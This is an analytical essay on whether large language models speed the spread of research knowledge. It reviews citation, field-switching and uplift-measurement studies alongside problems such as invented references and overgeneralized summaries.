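# Large language models, the spread of research knowledge, and the case for open or closed research

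## What it takes for research knowledge to spread

Diffusion is the spread of knowledge from the people who produced it to others who can use it. For most of the history of science, a new result first reached colleagues, students and the readers of a few journals, and reached other fields years later, if at all. Cheap printing, mass university education and the internet each sped up diffusion. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, may be speeding it up again. An LLM learns from an enormous body of text, including research papers, and can answer questions, explain a document at whatever level the user asks for, and write working code.

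Whether LLMs have this effect matters to an older dispute about when to publish research. Scientists publish by default because open results let others check the work and build on it. But a small part of research could also help someone do serious harm, and the case for withholding it rests on information hazards, the risks that come from spreading true information. The dispute now also covers AI models, which a developer can give away, sell access to, or keep in-house. If LLMs let many more people use published research, publishing has larger consequences, both good and bad, than it did ten years ago.

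### A claim that evidence can test

A testable version of the common but vague claim that AI "democratizes knowledge" is that LLMs let more people use a given finding, or let them use it sooner, than earlier trends and search engines would have allowed.

The comparison at the end matters most. Free preprints, online lectures and shared code were already speeding up diffusion before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so faster spread in 2026 than in 2016 does not by itself show that LLMs helped. An LLM's success at explaining a paper doesn't show this either, if the same reader could have understood the paper just as well after an hour with a search engine. The words "a given finding" mean that growth in the number of findings does not count. "More people" and "sooner" can also occur separately. An LLM might bring a method to the same specialists a year earlier and to nobody else, or it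 might bring a decades-old method to amateurs who would never have learned it alone.

Experimenters can test the claim that LLMs help research knowledge spread by giving the same task to people with an LLM and to people with only a search engine. They can also measure how long new methods take to reach other fields and check whether the trend changed after 2022, though other things changed in those years too. If the two groups do equally well, or the trend stays the same, the result doesn't support the claim for that task or field, but it could still hold for others.

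### Access, absorption and application

In a harmless example, a historian wants to know how many workshops a sixteenth-century town had. Two incomplete lists survive, a tax roll with 120 workshops and a guild register with 90, and 60 workshops appear on both. Ecologists have long solved the same problem for fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and count the marked ones. With *n*₁ fish in the first catch, *n*₂ in the second and *m* in both, the estimate for the whole lake is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*. For the workshops, that gives 120 × 90 / 60 = 180. The two lists name 150 different workshops, so about 30 appear on neither.

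Access means getting hold of the method. A paywall may prevent this, but the historian's bigger problem is not knowing what the method is called. Ecologists call it "capture–recapture", a term that someone looking for lost workshops is unlikely to search for.

Absorbing the formula means understanding it, and above all understanding when it fails. It holds only if being on one list does not change a workshop's chance of being on the other. Suppose the tax collector copied fifteen names from the guild register that he would otherwise have missed. Correcting for this means removing those fifteen from both the tax roll and the overlap, which raises the estimate to 105 × 90 / 45 = 210 and doubles the number of lost workshops from 30 to 60.

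Application means using the method on real material. The historian has to decide whether two spellings of a name refer to the same man, work out a margin of error, and perhaps find a third list to test the result against. In a laboratory science, application also requires equipment, materials and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey.

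At the access stage, an LLM can name the method and suggest papers on it, given a plain description of the historian's problem. At the absorption stage, it can explain the independence condition using tax rolls instead of fish, and answer follow-up questions. At the application stage, it can write the code, suggest ways to match the names and help find errors, but someone still has to visit the archive.

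An LLM also makes it easier to apply a method while absorbing hardly any of it. The historian can paste both lists into a chatbot and get back 180 without ever hearing of independence. Statistical software made this possible decades ago, but only for people who knew which menu to open, and a chatbot doesn't require even that. The answer is only as reliable as the checks the program happened to run.

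In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave that name to a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. Companies that do their own research gain its results and also become better at using other people's research.

Cohen and Levinthal based much of their argument on the psychology of individual learning, so it also applies to people outside firms. They cite a 1984 experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second one, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP. On this account, learning is cumulative. It is hardest in unfamiliar subjects, and a person's expertise changes only gradually. Brief exposure teaches little, because people retain and reuse what they have worked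 at. This is reason to doubt that the historian with the pasted lists could do it again unaided.

Cohen and Levinthal noted that in many firms one employee acts as a "gatekeeper" who follows outside research and translates it for colleagues. They warned that a gatekeeper may not be enough, because the colleagues need relevant background of their own. An LLM is roughly a gatekeeper for anyone with an internet connection, but the warning may not apply to it. A human gatekeeper has other work to do, while an LLM can explain prerequisites at as basic a level as the reader likes, and so may supply the missing background too. In that case, outsiders stand to gain most. But if readers need background to ask the right question and notice a wrong answer, LLMs will mostly help people who were already close to the field, and knowledge will spread more among experts than to the public.

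### What diffusion is not

LLMs help researchers write papers faster, but a paper spreads knowledge only if someone takes it up, and a large increase in papers can slow diffusion by making the useful ones harder to find. Growth in the number of people who use LLMs, which economists and governments often call "AI diffusion", is the spread of a tool rather than of research knowledge. Using ChatGPT to tidy up emails, for example, brings someone no closer to any research finding.

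It is easy to confuse a discovery made by AI with the spread of existing research, and OpenAI's own staff have done so. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager there, announced in a post that has since disappeared that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, questions left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs the problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing research that he had missed.

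The true story is better evidence about diffusion than the false one, because an LLM found solutions in the literature that the man who keeps the catalog did not have. The Decoder adds that Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, sees AI's most immediate use in his field as speeding up tedious tasks such as literature searches. The episode concerns only access to the old proofs and gives no reason to think that anyone understood them better.

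### How fast knowledge spread before LLMs

Some research knowledge spread very fast even before large language models. CRISPR-Cas9 is a gene-editing tool that biologists adapted from a bacterial defense against viruses. A strand of RNA guides a protein, Cas9, to a chosen stretch of DNA, and the protein cuts it. According to Harvard Magazine's *What Is a Gene Drive?* (2016), Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier first described the system's function in 2012, and George Church and Feng Zhang, working separately, first used it in human cells in early 2013.

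In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival, the philosopher Toby Ord says that students in science competitions were using CRISPR within about two years of the breakthrough. He says the same of gene drives, which are genetic changes that pass to far more than the usual half of an organism's offspring. The dates above support this speed for professionals, but Ord is the only source here for the claim about students. Students in these competitions also tend to have a laboratory and a supervisor, so the example applies to beginners with good support, not to the general public. Still, all of this happened years before ChatGPT, and LLMs can save little time when a technique already reaches students within two years.

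Other research was in print for decades before it was completed. In the 1980s Tadeusz Balaban, a researcher at Rutgers University, developed techniques for showing that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had completed the job by building on his work. A committee of five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the result in November. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that Balaban's program had no obvious obstacle but was very complicated, and that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s".

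Specialists could read both bodies of work soon after they appeared, so access does not explain the difference between two years and forty. CRISPR was easy to adopt because changing the RNA makes the same protein cut somewhere else. Balaban's techniques took years of study, and the people who might have learned them had other things to do. If LLMs make a large difference to diffusion, it should show up among findings like Balaban's, where the papers were available but few people had time to study them.

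### What can be open or closed

In arguments about AI, "open" can refer to findings, methods and data, the use of a model, or the model itself, and people who disagree about openness often have different meanings in mind. A research group can publish a finding but withhold the methods and data behind it. A developer can let the public use a model through a website or paid service without releasing the model itself.

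A developer can also publish a model's weights, the billions of numerical parameters that encode what it learned in training. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, users can run an open-weight model on their own hardware and alter it, while a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude runs on a system that the company oversees, and users cannot modify its weights. "Open source" is a separate label for models whose source code is public. Some models, including Kimi from the Chinese company Moonshot, are both open-weight and open source.

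A company can publish research findings without releasing the model that produced them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing new results from an internal model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the release contains 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, drawn from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems. Anyone can read the manuscripts, which carry an open-source license.

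OpenAI disclosed only part of its methods. It released ten summaries of the model's reasoning and an estimate of the computing used, equal on average to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, one of its paid services. For many proofs, it supplied a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. A panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the model's name.

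OpenAI kept the model itself in-house, so it was more closed than Claude, which the public can use through a service. That may be temporary. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *奥特曼：攻下千禧难题的GPT，即将上线* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early November that the model was the next GPT and would come out soon. If OpenAI handles it like its earlier flagship models, people will be able to use it, but the weights will remain private.

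Publication gave mathematicians access to the proofs and a chance to find mistakes. On October 7 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Mathematicians have so far struggled to absorb the results. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who found one of his favorite problems in the collection, tried to read the paper, and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it out as unintelligible. Even before the release, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, had warned in an open letter that the AI companies' approach risked closing off lines of inquiry without producing understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter,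 according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

If a computer has checked a Lean proof and found no errors, there are strong grounds for believing the statement as coded, but a reader may learn little from the proof about why the statement is true. The code may also not match the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge examined an earlier proof by the same model, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and found that the Lean version does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's.

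For Yang–Mills, the committee released about a million lines of Lean code, but the 1,147-page proof in ordinary mathematical prose had not yet been released when Mint reported the committee's verdict. The five physicists had satisfied themselves that the code addressed the right problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the prose proof.

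## Whether knowledge is moving faster among scientists

Most scientists use LLMs for routine tasks such as finding and summarizing papers, writing code and putting results into English. The most direct test of whether this makes findings spread faster is to measure the time from a finding's publication to its first use in another field or in a patent, and check whether that time has shrunk since 2022.

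None of the studies discussed below does that, with patents or anything else. They track quantities that should change along with it: the age of the papers scientists read and cite, how often scientists publish outside their own field, and whether long-run trends in scientific writing change after the release of ChatGPT. These are loose substitutes. A citation, for example, shows that an author came across a paper, or at least its title, but not that the author used it.

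### What scientists read and cite

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, which became the first AI search tool that large numbers of people used. The launch unintentionally created the nearest thing to an experiment. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, used it to compare readers who came from Bing with readers who came from Google on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers for free, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Their records covered 246 million views and downloads, and showed which document each user opened and which of the two search engines had led them there.

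The method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in what Bing users opened after the launch and subtracts the change among Google users over the same period. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a burst of new papers on a popular topic, cancels out. After the subtraction, Bing users opened books at a 26.3 percent higher rate. The median age of the papers they opened fell by 0.18 years, or about two months, and those papers had fewer citations than before.

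The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. That could be wrong if people curious about AI, who may read newer work anyway, moved to Bing to try it. But many people who arrived from Bing presumably never opened the chatbot, so the effect on those who did could be larger than these averages.

Two months is a small change. The result for books is more interesting, because books on arXiv were always free to open and the obstacle was their length. Kusumegi and colleagues think the chatbot could bring up material from deep inside long texts. If so, it helped with the same kind of neglect that Balaban's papers suffered, although a scientist can open a book without coming close to mastering it.

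People can read more widely without changing what they cite, so Kusumegi and colleagues also examined 101.6 million citations in papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). Because nobody had recorded which authors used an LLM, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, noted how the mix of words changed, and searched later abstracts for the same pattern. They counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract that showed it.

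Compared with a control group of non-users, adopters went on to cite work that was on average 0.379 years (about four and a half months) newer and had 2.34 percent less citation impact. They were also 11.9 percent more likely to cite books, though that difference was not statistically significant on SSRN.

This is weaker evidence than the Bing comparison. Someone who starts using an LLM may also be moving to a fast-growing topic where most of the literature is new. Kusumegi and colleagues also believe that LLMs had mostly affected writing until then, which makes it less clear that a chatbot found the younger references. They do not claim to have shown causation. Still, both comparisons are evidence against the common fear that AI would send everyone to the same few classics.

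### The pull of famous papers

That fear comes from tests of the models on their own. Andres Algaba and colleagues took 166 machine-learning papers, hid the references and asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 to supply them. According to the summary in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), only 64 to 68 percent of the suggested papers existed. The real ones had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the original references. In a larger test with GPT-4o and 10,000 papers from many disciplines, about 90 percent of the real suggestions were in the most-cited tenth of their field.

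More recent models also tend to suggest highly cited papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) covers ten of them, including two small versions of GPT-5. The real papers they suggested had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, while the typical paper in the four fields tested had 50 to 100. Between 77 and 92 percent of the suggested works were free to read, probably because free papers make up much of the text that developers train models on. Authors who publish openly may therefore be more likely to have their work appear in a chatbot's answer.

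Fame does not fully explain the pattern. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) showed models 30 candidate papers at a time and let them cite at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the experimenters invented the authors' names, shuffled the years and hid the citation counts. The models still concentrated their citations on the same papers and passed over many others, while experts in the field showed no comparable effect. Even the best combination of the eleven models removed less than half of the excess concentration, so consulting several chatbots gives a scientist less variety than one might hope.

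One result from this line of work suggests that LLMs could help knowledge spread. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citation sentences from 1,746 conference papers on language processing and had six LLMs write replacements. The models chose popular papers more often than the human authors had. But they also cited researchers further away in the coauthorship network, whereas people often cite their collaborators and others close to them. This might help a good paper from an unfamiliar group, provided that the paper is already well known.

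It is less clear whether the models lean toward old papers. Liu and colleagues found that they did, but *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports that Algaba and colleagues found a preference for more recent work.

This need not contradict the finding that LLM users read and cite less famous work. Algaba and colleagues tested what a model produces alone, largely from memory, while Kusumegi and colleagues observed what people did with a model's help. Bing's chatbot could search the web, so it could suggest a new paper even if that paper hardly appeared in the training data. Scientists also already know the classics, and may ignore those suggestions and keep the unfamiliar ones.

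*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) conflicts more directly with the Kusumegi paper, although the two share four of the former's six authors. Zhao and colleagues looked at papers that cite nonexistent works, a sign that someone took references from a chatbot without checking them. The real references in those papers tended to be to more productive and influential scientists than the references in comparable papers.

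Both results could be right, because a new, little-cited paper by a famous scientist counts as broader reading in the Kusumegi data and as deference to famous scientists in the Zhao data. People who leave invented references in their papers are also unlikely to be typical LLM users, and they may have cited mostly famous scientists before they used LLMs. Kusumegi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing the same authors before and after they adopted LLMs.

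The Kusumegi data stop in June 2024, around the time invented references began their steepest rise. Zhao and colleagues tentatively link that rise to newer tools that search for sources and write the citations automatically. So the broadening that Kusumegi and colleagues found is reasonably good evidence about early users, but it may not hold for people who now let a program assemble the whole reference list.

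### Writing in a second language

Scientists also have to write up what they learn before it can spread, and in most sciences they have to do so in English. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted LLMs went on to post more papers than similar researchers who had not: 36.2 percent more on arXiv, 52.9 percent more on bioRxiv and 59.8 percent more on SSRN. Kusumegi and colleagues excluded the core subfields of AI research, which were growing quickly for other reasons.

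The gains were largest for people who probably write English as a second language. Among scholars with Asian names at institutions in Asia, output rose 43.0 percent on arXiv, 89.3 percent on bioRxiv and 88.9 percent on SSRN. Among scholars with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, the increases ranged from 23.7 percent on arXiv to 46.2 percent on SSRN. Names are a crude guide to first language. When Kusumegi and colleagues compared scholars with Asian names inside and outside English-speaking countries, the difference in gains was statistically significant only on bioRxiv.

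The size of all these gains is uncertain because an author's "adoption" of an LLM is dated by a paper that a detector flags. An author in a productive spell posts more papers, any of which might be flagged, so part of the increase may come from the spell itself. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report that the increase persists under several other ways of detecting LLM use.

More papers do not necessarily mean more diffusion, but the language result is relevant. A finding does not spread if it goes unpublished because its author dreads writing it up in English, and LLMs seem to have lowered that barrier for a large part of the world's scientists.

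The same tools have made it harder for readers to judge what is worth their time, because anyone can now produce in a minute the kind of careful, sophisticated prose that used to suggest years of work. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of each paper's writing using sentence length and syllables per word. More complex prose went with a better chance of acceptance by a journal or conference among papers written without an LLM, but with a worse chance among LLM-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference.

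Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer judge papers by their writing will rely instead on the author's reputation and university. That would take away some of what the newcomers had gained. It would also slow the spread of research, because a rejected paper reaches fewer readers, and this slowdown could not be detected in any of their reading data.

### Moving into other fields

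Chatbots that explain unfamiliar terms and write unfamiliar code should make it easier for scientists to work in other fields, and scientists who move take their knowledge with them. In *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a public database that sorts papers into 26 fields to trace the publication records of 775,323 scientists, most of them in or near biomedicine. The share who published in at least one field that was new to them rose from 30.4 percent in 2022 to 35.5 percent in 2025.

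Zheng and colleagues fitted a straight line to the shares from 2011 to 2022 and extended it to 2025. They report that the actual 2025 share, 35.5 percent, was 23.2 percent above the share the line predicted. The predicted share must therefore have been 35.5 / 1.232, or about 28.8 percent, which is lower than the actual share in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

The gap between 35.5 and 28.8 is 6.7 percentage points. The share rose 5.1 points after 2022. The other 1.6 points, about a quarter of the gap, depend on the assumption that the share would otherwise have fallen below its 2022 level. The rise is 17 percent when measured against 2022 and 23 percent when measured against the straight-line projection.

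How much the line matters varies with the measure. The last column below comes from dividing the 2025 values by the reported excess.

| Measure (Zheng and colleagues) | 2022 | 2025 | Implied trend value for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists publishing in a field new to them | 30.4% | 35.5% | 28.8% |
| Average number of fields per scientist | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Rao–Stirling index of a scientist's papers | 0.176 | 0.199 | 0.176 |

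The Rao–Stirling index combines the number of fields a scientist publishes in with how far apart those fields are. If *p*(*c*) is the share of a scientist's papers in field *c*, and *d*(*c*, *k*) is the distance between fields *c* and *k*, the index is the sum of *p*(*c*) × *p*(*k*) × *d*(*c*, *k*) over all pairs of fields. Two fields are far apart if papers rarely cite both. A cardiologist who also publishes in electrical engineering therefore scores higher than one who also publishes in nursing.

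Zheng and colleagues used another measure, the "pivot", which is how far the mix of fields in a paper's references departs from the mix in the same author's papers over the previous three years. It runs from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). The pivot fell from 0.236 in 2011 to 0.226 in 2022, then rose to 0.242 in 2025. The rise looks like a sharp turn after the earlier decline, but the 2025 value is only 0.006 above the 2011 value.

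Zheng and colleagues' choice of scientists might also have exaggerated the rise. They included only scientists with at least three papers in the sample from 2023 to 2025, so everyone was active in the years when field-switching went up. People who publish more have more chances to enter a new field. The increase remained when Zheng and colleagues compared scientists with their own earlier records and adjusted for the number of papers.

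The share of references that point outside a paper's own field is the closest measure of diffusion in this study, because it captures findings that move between fields even when scientists do not. It reached 37.4 percent in 2025, which is 6.1 percent, or about two percentage points, above the trend. This departure is much smaller than the one for scientists entering new fields.

To test whether LLMs contributed to these changes, Zheng and colleagues estimated the share of each scientist's text from 2023 to 2025 that resembled LLM output. They compared about 244,000 heavy users, whose share averaged at least 15 percent, with about 212,000 light users, whose share averaged at most 5 percent. They matched the two groups on career stage, field, type of country and recent output. The heavy users ranged more widely, but they had already done so before 2023, when almost nobody had an LLM to write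 with.

The gap between the groups widened after 2023, for which there are two possible explanations. LLMs may have helped adventurous scientists become more adventurous. Or these scientists may have been drifting away from the rest anyway, and the same curiosity that drew them to new fields also drew them to new tools. Matching on field and seniority cannot separate these explanations, because the groups also differ in their appetite for unfamiliar work, which nobody measured. Zheng and colleagues favor a mixture of both and make no causal claim.

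Differences by age are also hard to explain if LLMs alone drove the change. Younger scientists have more LLM-like text in their papers, yet their pivots stayed about the same. The increase came mostly from senior scientists, whose average pivot rose from 0.223 to 0.256. Zheng and colleagues suggest that junior scientists need a recognizable specialty to win grants and promotion. If that is right, LLMs make it easier to learn a new field but don't reduce the career risk of entering it.

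Scientists in low- and middle-income countries where English is not a main language also moved further, from 0.270 to 0.315. Zheng and colleagues attribute most of this change to scientists in China. The change fits the idea that LLMs help people read English as well as write it, but China's research funding and priorities also changed in those years.

LLMs may also be replacing some of what colleagues used to provide. Scientists whose collaborators come from many fields tend to publish across many fields themselves. This link was weaker among heavy LLM users and weakened further after 2022, possibly because they relied less on collaborators for expertise in other fields. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, the chatbot may have taken over part of the gatekeeper's role. However, the share of papers with at least one cross-field collaborator rose from 70.1 percent in 2022 to 76.0 percent in 2025.

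Some of the movement is toward AI. *Adapting to LLMs* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,106 researchers who had published work related to LLMs and found that those from outside AI increasingly used the models for applied, interdisciplinary research. In the Zheng data, AI is one of the subfields where more authors published alongside their biomedical work. A radiologist who tests a chatbot on X-ray reports would count as exploring a new field, but that would show interest in chatbots spreading.

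### Few breaks in the long trends

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, reached a much more skeptical conclusion. They examined the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. For each measure they fitted a line that may bend once, in 2022:

*y* = *a* + *β*₁ × (year − 2015) + *β*₂ × max(0, year − 2022)

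Here *β*₁ is the yearly change before the bend, and *β*₂ is how much that change differs afterward. If LLMs made no difference, and nothing else changed in 2022, *β*₂ should be close to zero. Word choice did change, as "underscore" and "establish" surged and plain words such as "good" declined. For most other measures, including the share of scientific terms and the number of coauthors, Bekkerman and colleagues could not detect a bend.

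A test like this can easily miss a real change in a trend. Each line has eleven yearly points, only three of them after 2022. Because Bekkerman and colleagues tested five disciplines at once, they also set a strict threshold, accepting a bend only if chance would produce one that large less than 1 percent of the time. In the health sciences, the number of different words in an average paper had been growing by 24 a year and grew by 56 a year after 2022, but that change did not meet the threshold. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against a sudden upheaval in scientific writing than against a moderate change.

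One of the few clear changes in trend is in how much papers cite earlier research. Before 2022, the average reference list grew by 0.9 entries a year in the health sciences and 1.2 in the life sciences. Afterward, it grew by 2.6 and 3.1. In computer science, growth slowed from 2.1 entries a year to 0.4. Bekkerman and colleagues suspect that biomedical researchers had recently begun to use LLMs for literature reviews and that computer scientists had turned to AI tools earlier. They offer no direct evidence for this, and longer lists can reflect padding as easily as wider reading.

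Another change in publishing trends supports the idea that language barriers have fallen. The yearly number of computer science papers from Asia had been rising by about 1,000 a year, and after 2022 it rose by about 4,500 a year. North America's yearly increase went from about 1,200 to 3,500. Computer science includes AI research, which boomed in those years, so LLMs' help with writing can explain only part of the faster growth.

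Zheng and colleagues found scientists moving into new fields, while Bekkerman and colleagues found that the range of topics in most disciplines barely changed. These findings are compatible. If a hundred biologists took up engineering problems and a hundred engineers took up biological ones, all of them would have entered a new field, but the overall mix of papers would look the same. Bekkerman and colleagues measured this mix by checking how much the technical terms overlapped in randomly chosen pairs of papers. Biomedical papers at first seemed to be growing more alike after 2022, but most of that effect disappeared once the researchers removed 105 stock phrases found in licenses, disclosures and similar boilerplate.

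*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) did find narrowing. The study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences since 1980. Scientists who used AI methods in their research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. As a group, though, the AI papers covered a range 4.63 percent narrower than the other papers did. The researchers measured this by representing each paper as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together, then comparing how wide an area samples of papers span.

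In this study, "AI" means AI used as a research method, most commonly older statistical techniques and the image-recognition networks of the 2010s, so the findings are not an assessment of chatbots. A chemist who asks ChatGPT to explain a paper counts as an AI user only if the title or abstract of the chemist's own paper mentions AI. Hao and colleagues say that their preliminary results for the years since 2023 look similar to those for earlier periods. They attribute the narrowing mainly to AI methods' need for large amounts of data, which leads the people who use them to concentrate on topics where data is plentiful.

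They also found that papers citing an AI paper cover a 3.46 percent wider range of research than papers citing a non-AI one, so an individual AI finding spreads slightly further. But papers that cite the same AI work are 22 percent less likely to cite each other, which means the people using a popular result take less notice of one another. If chatbots have the same effect, discoveries could be put to use sooner, but their users could have less of the later exchange in which much of the correction and improvement happens.

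### Whether the knowledge arrives intact

Faster spread helps little if what reaches people differs from what the researchers found. The crudest error is a reference to a paper that does not exist. LLMs generate these because an invented title, with plausible authors and a real journal, statistically resembles a real one. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a test of 13 models in which 14 to 95 percent of the references they produced were false.

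Zhao and colleagues tried to measure how many such references end up in the literature. They checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers against large databases and then against Google Scholar. Some real references fail this check because of misprints or obscure sources, but the failure rate had been fairly steady until late 2022, so they counted only the excess above that earlier rate. By August 2025, this excess was 0.21 percent of references on bioRxiv, 0.39 percent on arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN. In a sample of published biomedical papers, it was 0.27 percent.

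These rates are far below what the models produce when nobody checks their output, because most references still do not come from a chatbot and many authors evidently check the ones that do. The total is still large. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025 in the collections they studied, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year. The invented references are spread thinly over many papers rather than concentrated in a few worthless ones.

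Journal review catches few invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv papers with untraceable references through to journal publication, and 85.3 percent of the invented references were still there. Researchers who cite nonexistent work tend to be newcomers. On arXiv, the senior author had 62.1 percent fewer earlier papers than in comparable cases, and on SSRN about half had none. Newcomers stand to gain most from a tool that explains an unfamiliar literature, but they are also the least able to notice that one of its references is made up.

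An invented reference wastes a few minutes for a reader who looks it up, but more seriously, it shows that the author didn't read what they cited. Presumably the same author also cited real papers without reading them, for claims those papers may not make. Zhao and colleagues think this error is more common than invented titles, but there is no reliable way to count it yet. A rise in citations between fields could therefore include many that carry no knowledge from one field to the other.

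Summaries can also make findings sound broader than they are. A trial may show that a drug worked for the patients who took part, and a summary may report that the drug works. Linguists call the second statement a generic, which describes a whole category without specifying how many members it applies to. In earlier research, Peters and Chin-Yee found that LLMs often replace careful claims with generics when they summarize scientific texts.

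In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions, in generic, past-tense or hedged form, to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. They also ran the task 50 times each on ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Laypeople rated the generic claims as more broadly applicable and more credible than most of the scientists did. The two models gave even higher ratings, although Peters and colleagues had predicted that laypeople would give the highest.

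The result may help explain why the summaries drift toward broader claims, although rating a claim on a five-point scale is different from summarizing it, and a model's rating need not reflect anything like a belief. If a model treats "statins reduce heart attacks" as both broader and better supported than a specialist would, nothing in its output will show the reader that the claim has been broadened. A specialist can supply the missing qualifications from memory. A scientist new to the field may be closer to a layperson in this respect, which is a problem because people moving between fields are the ones who could benefit most from LLMs.

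Disagreement among researchers also gets lost. When Liu and colleagues had LLMs rewrite citation sentences, the models criticized the cited work significantly less often than the original human authors had. Criticism in later papers is one of the main ways newcomers to a field learn which well-known results specialists no longer trust. If a text mentions a disputed result approvingly, it spreads the result without the dispute.

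### The public sources that LLMs draw on

LLMs depend on text that people wrote for each other in public, and they may reduce the supply of it. Programmers have long posted their problems on Stack Overflow, a website where other programmers answer for free and anyone can read the exchange later. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead may get an answer sooner, but nobody else will see it. If enough people do the same, fewer new problems and solutions will be published, and future models will have less to learn from. The extreme version of this worry is called "knowledge collapse".

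How serious the loss is depends on which questions disappear. The public record loses almost nothing if people stop posting questions that someone answered well ten years ago, but if they stop posting about new software and unusual failures, it loses material that no model has been trained on yet. AI companies could make up some of the shortfall by training on their users' conversations, but a few firms would then hold that knowledge, and people could reach it only through those firms' models. Kusumegi, Zheng, Bekkerman and their colleagues all worked with research papers, so their results would not show a loss of this kind.

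The scientific literature has the opposite problem, because LLMs are adding to it. Developers often train new models on the same free papers that Zhao and colleagues examined, so a reference invented by one model can end up in the next one's training data. Invented references also become harder to catch, because search engines for research papers build some of their entries from other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that don't exist. A reader who looks up a doubtful reference may now find it listed there, with other papers citing it.

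## What non-specialists can do with a language model's help

Citation records don't cover people who never publish, so testing whether LLMs help them use research requires an experiment that compares people who have an LLM with people who have only the internet. Most of these experiments are about biology, because governments and AI companies worry that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Ordinary medical research requires many of the same skills, so the results are also evidence about how LLMs spread research knowledge for harmless uses.

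### How to measure uplift

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an LLM than with the best alternative, usually internet search. If *p*₁ is the share of people who succeed with an LLM and *p*₀ the share who succeed without one, researchers can report uplift as:

- the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀
- the risk ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀
- the odds ratio, [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

If 5 people in 100 succeed without an LLM and 17 in 100 succeed with one, the difference is 12 percentage points, the risk ratio is 3.4 and the odds ratio is about 3.9. The gap between the two ratios grows as success becomes more common. If 40 in 100 succeed without an LLM and 80 in 100 succeed with one, the risk ratio is 2 but the odds ratio is 6.

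Some writers define uplift without comparing AI to other tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, defines it as the ability of AI systems to do complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. By that definition, a chatbot provides uplift even if a search engine would have worked just as well.

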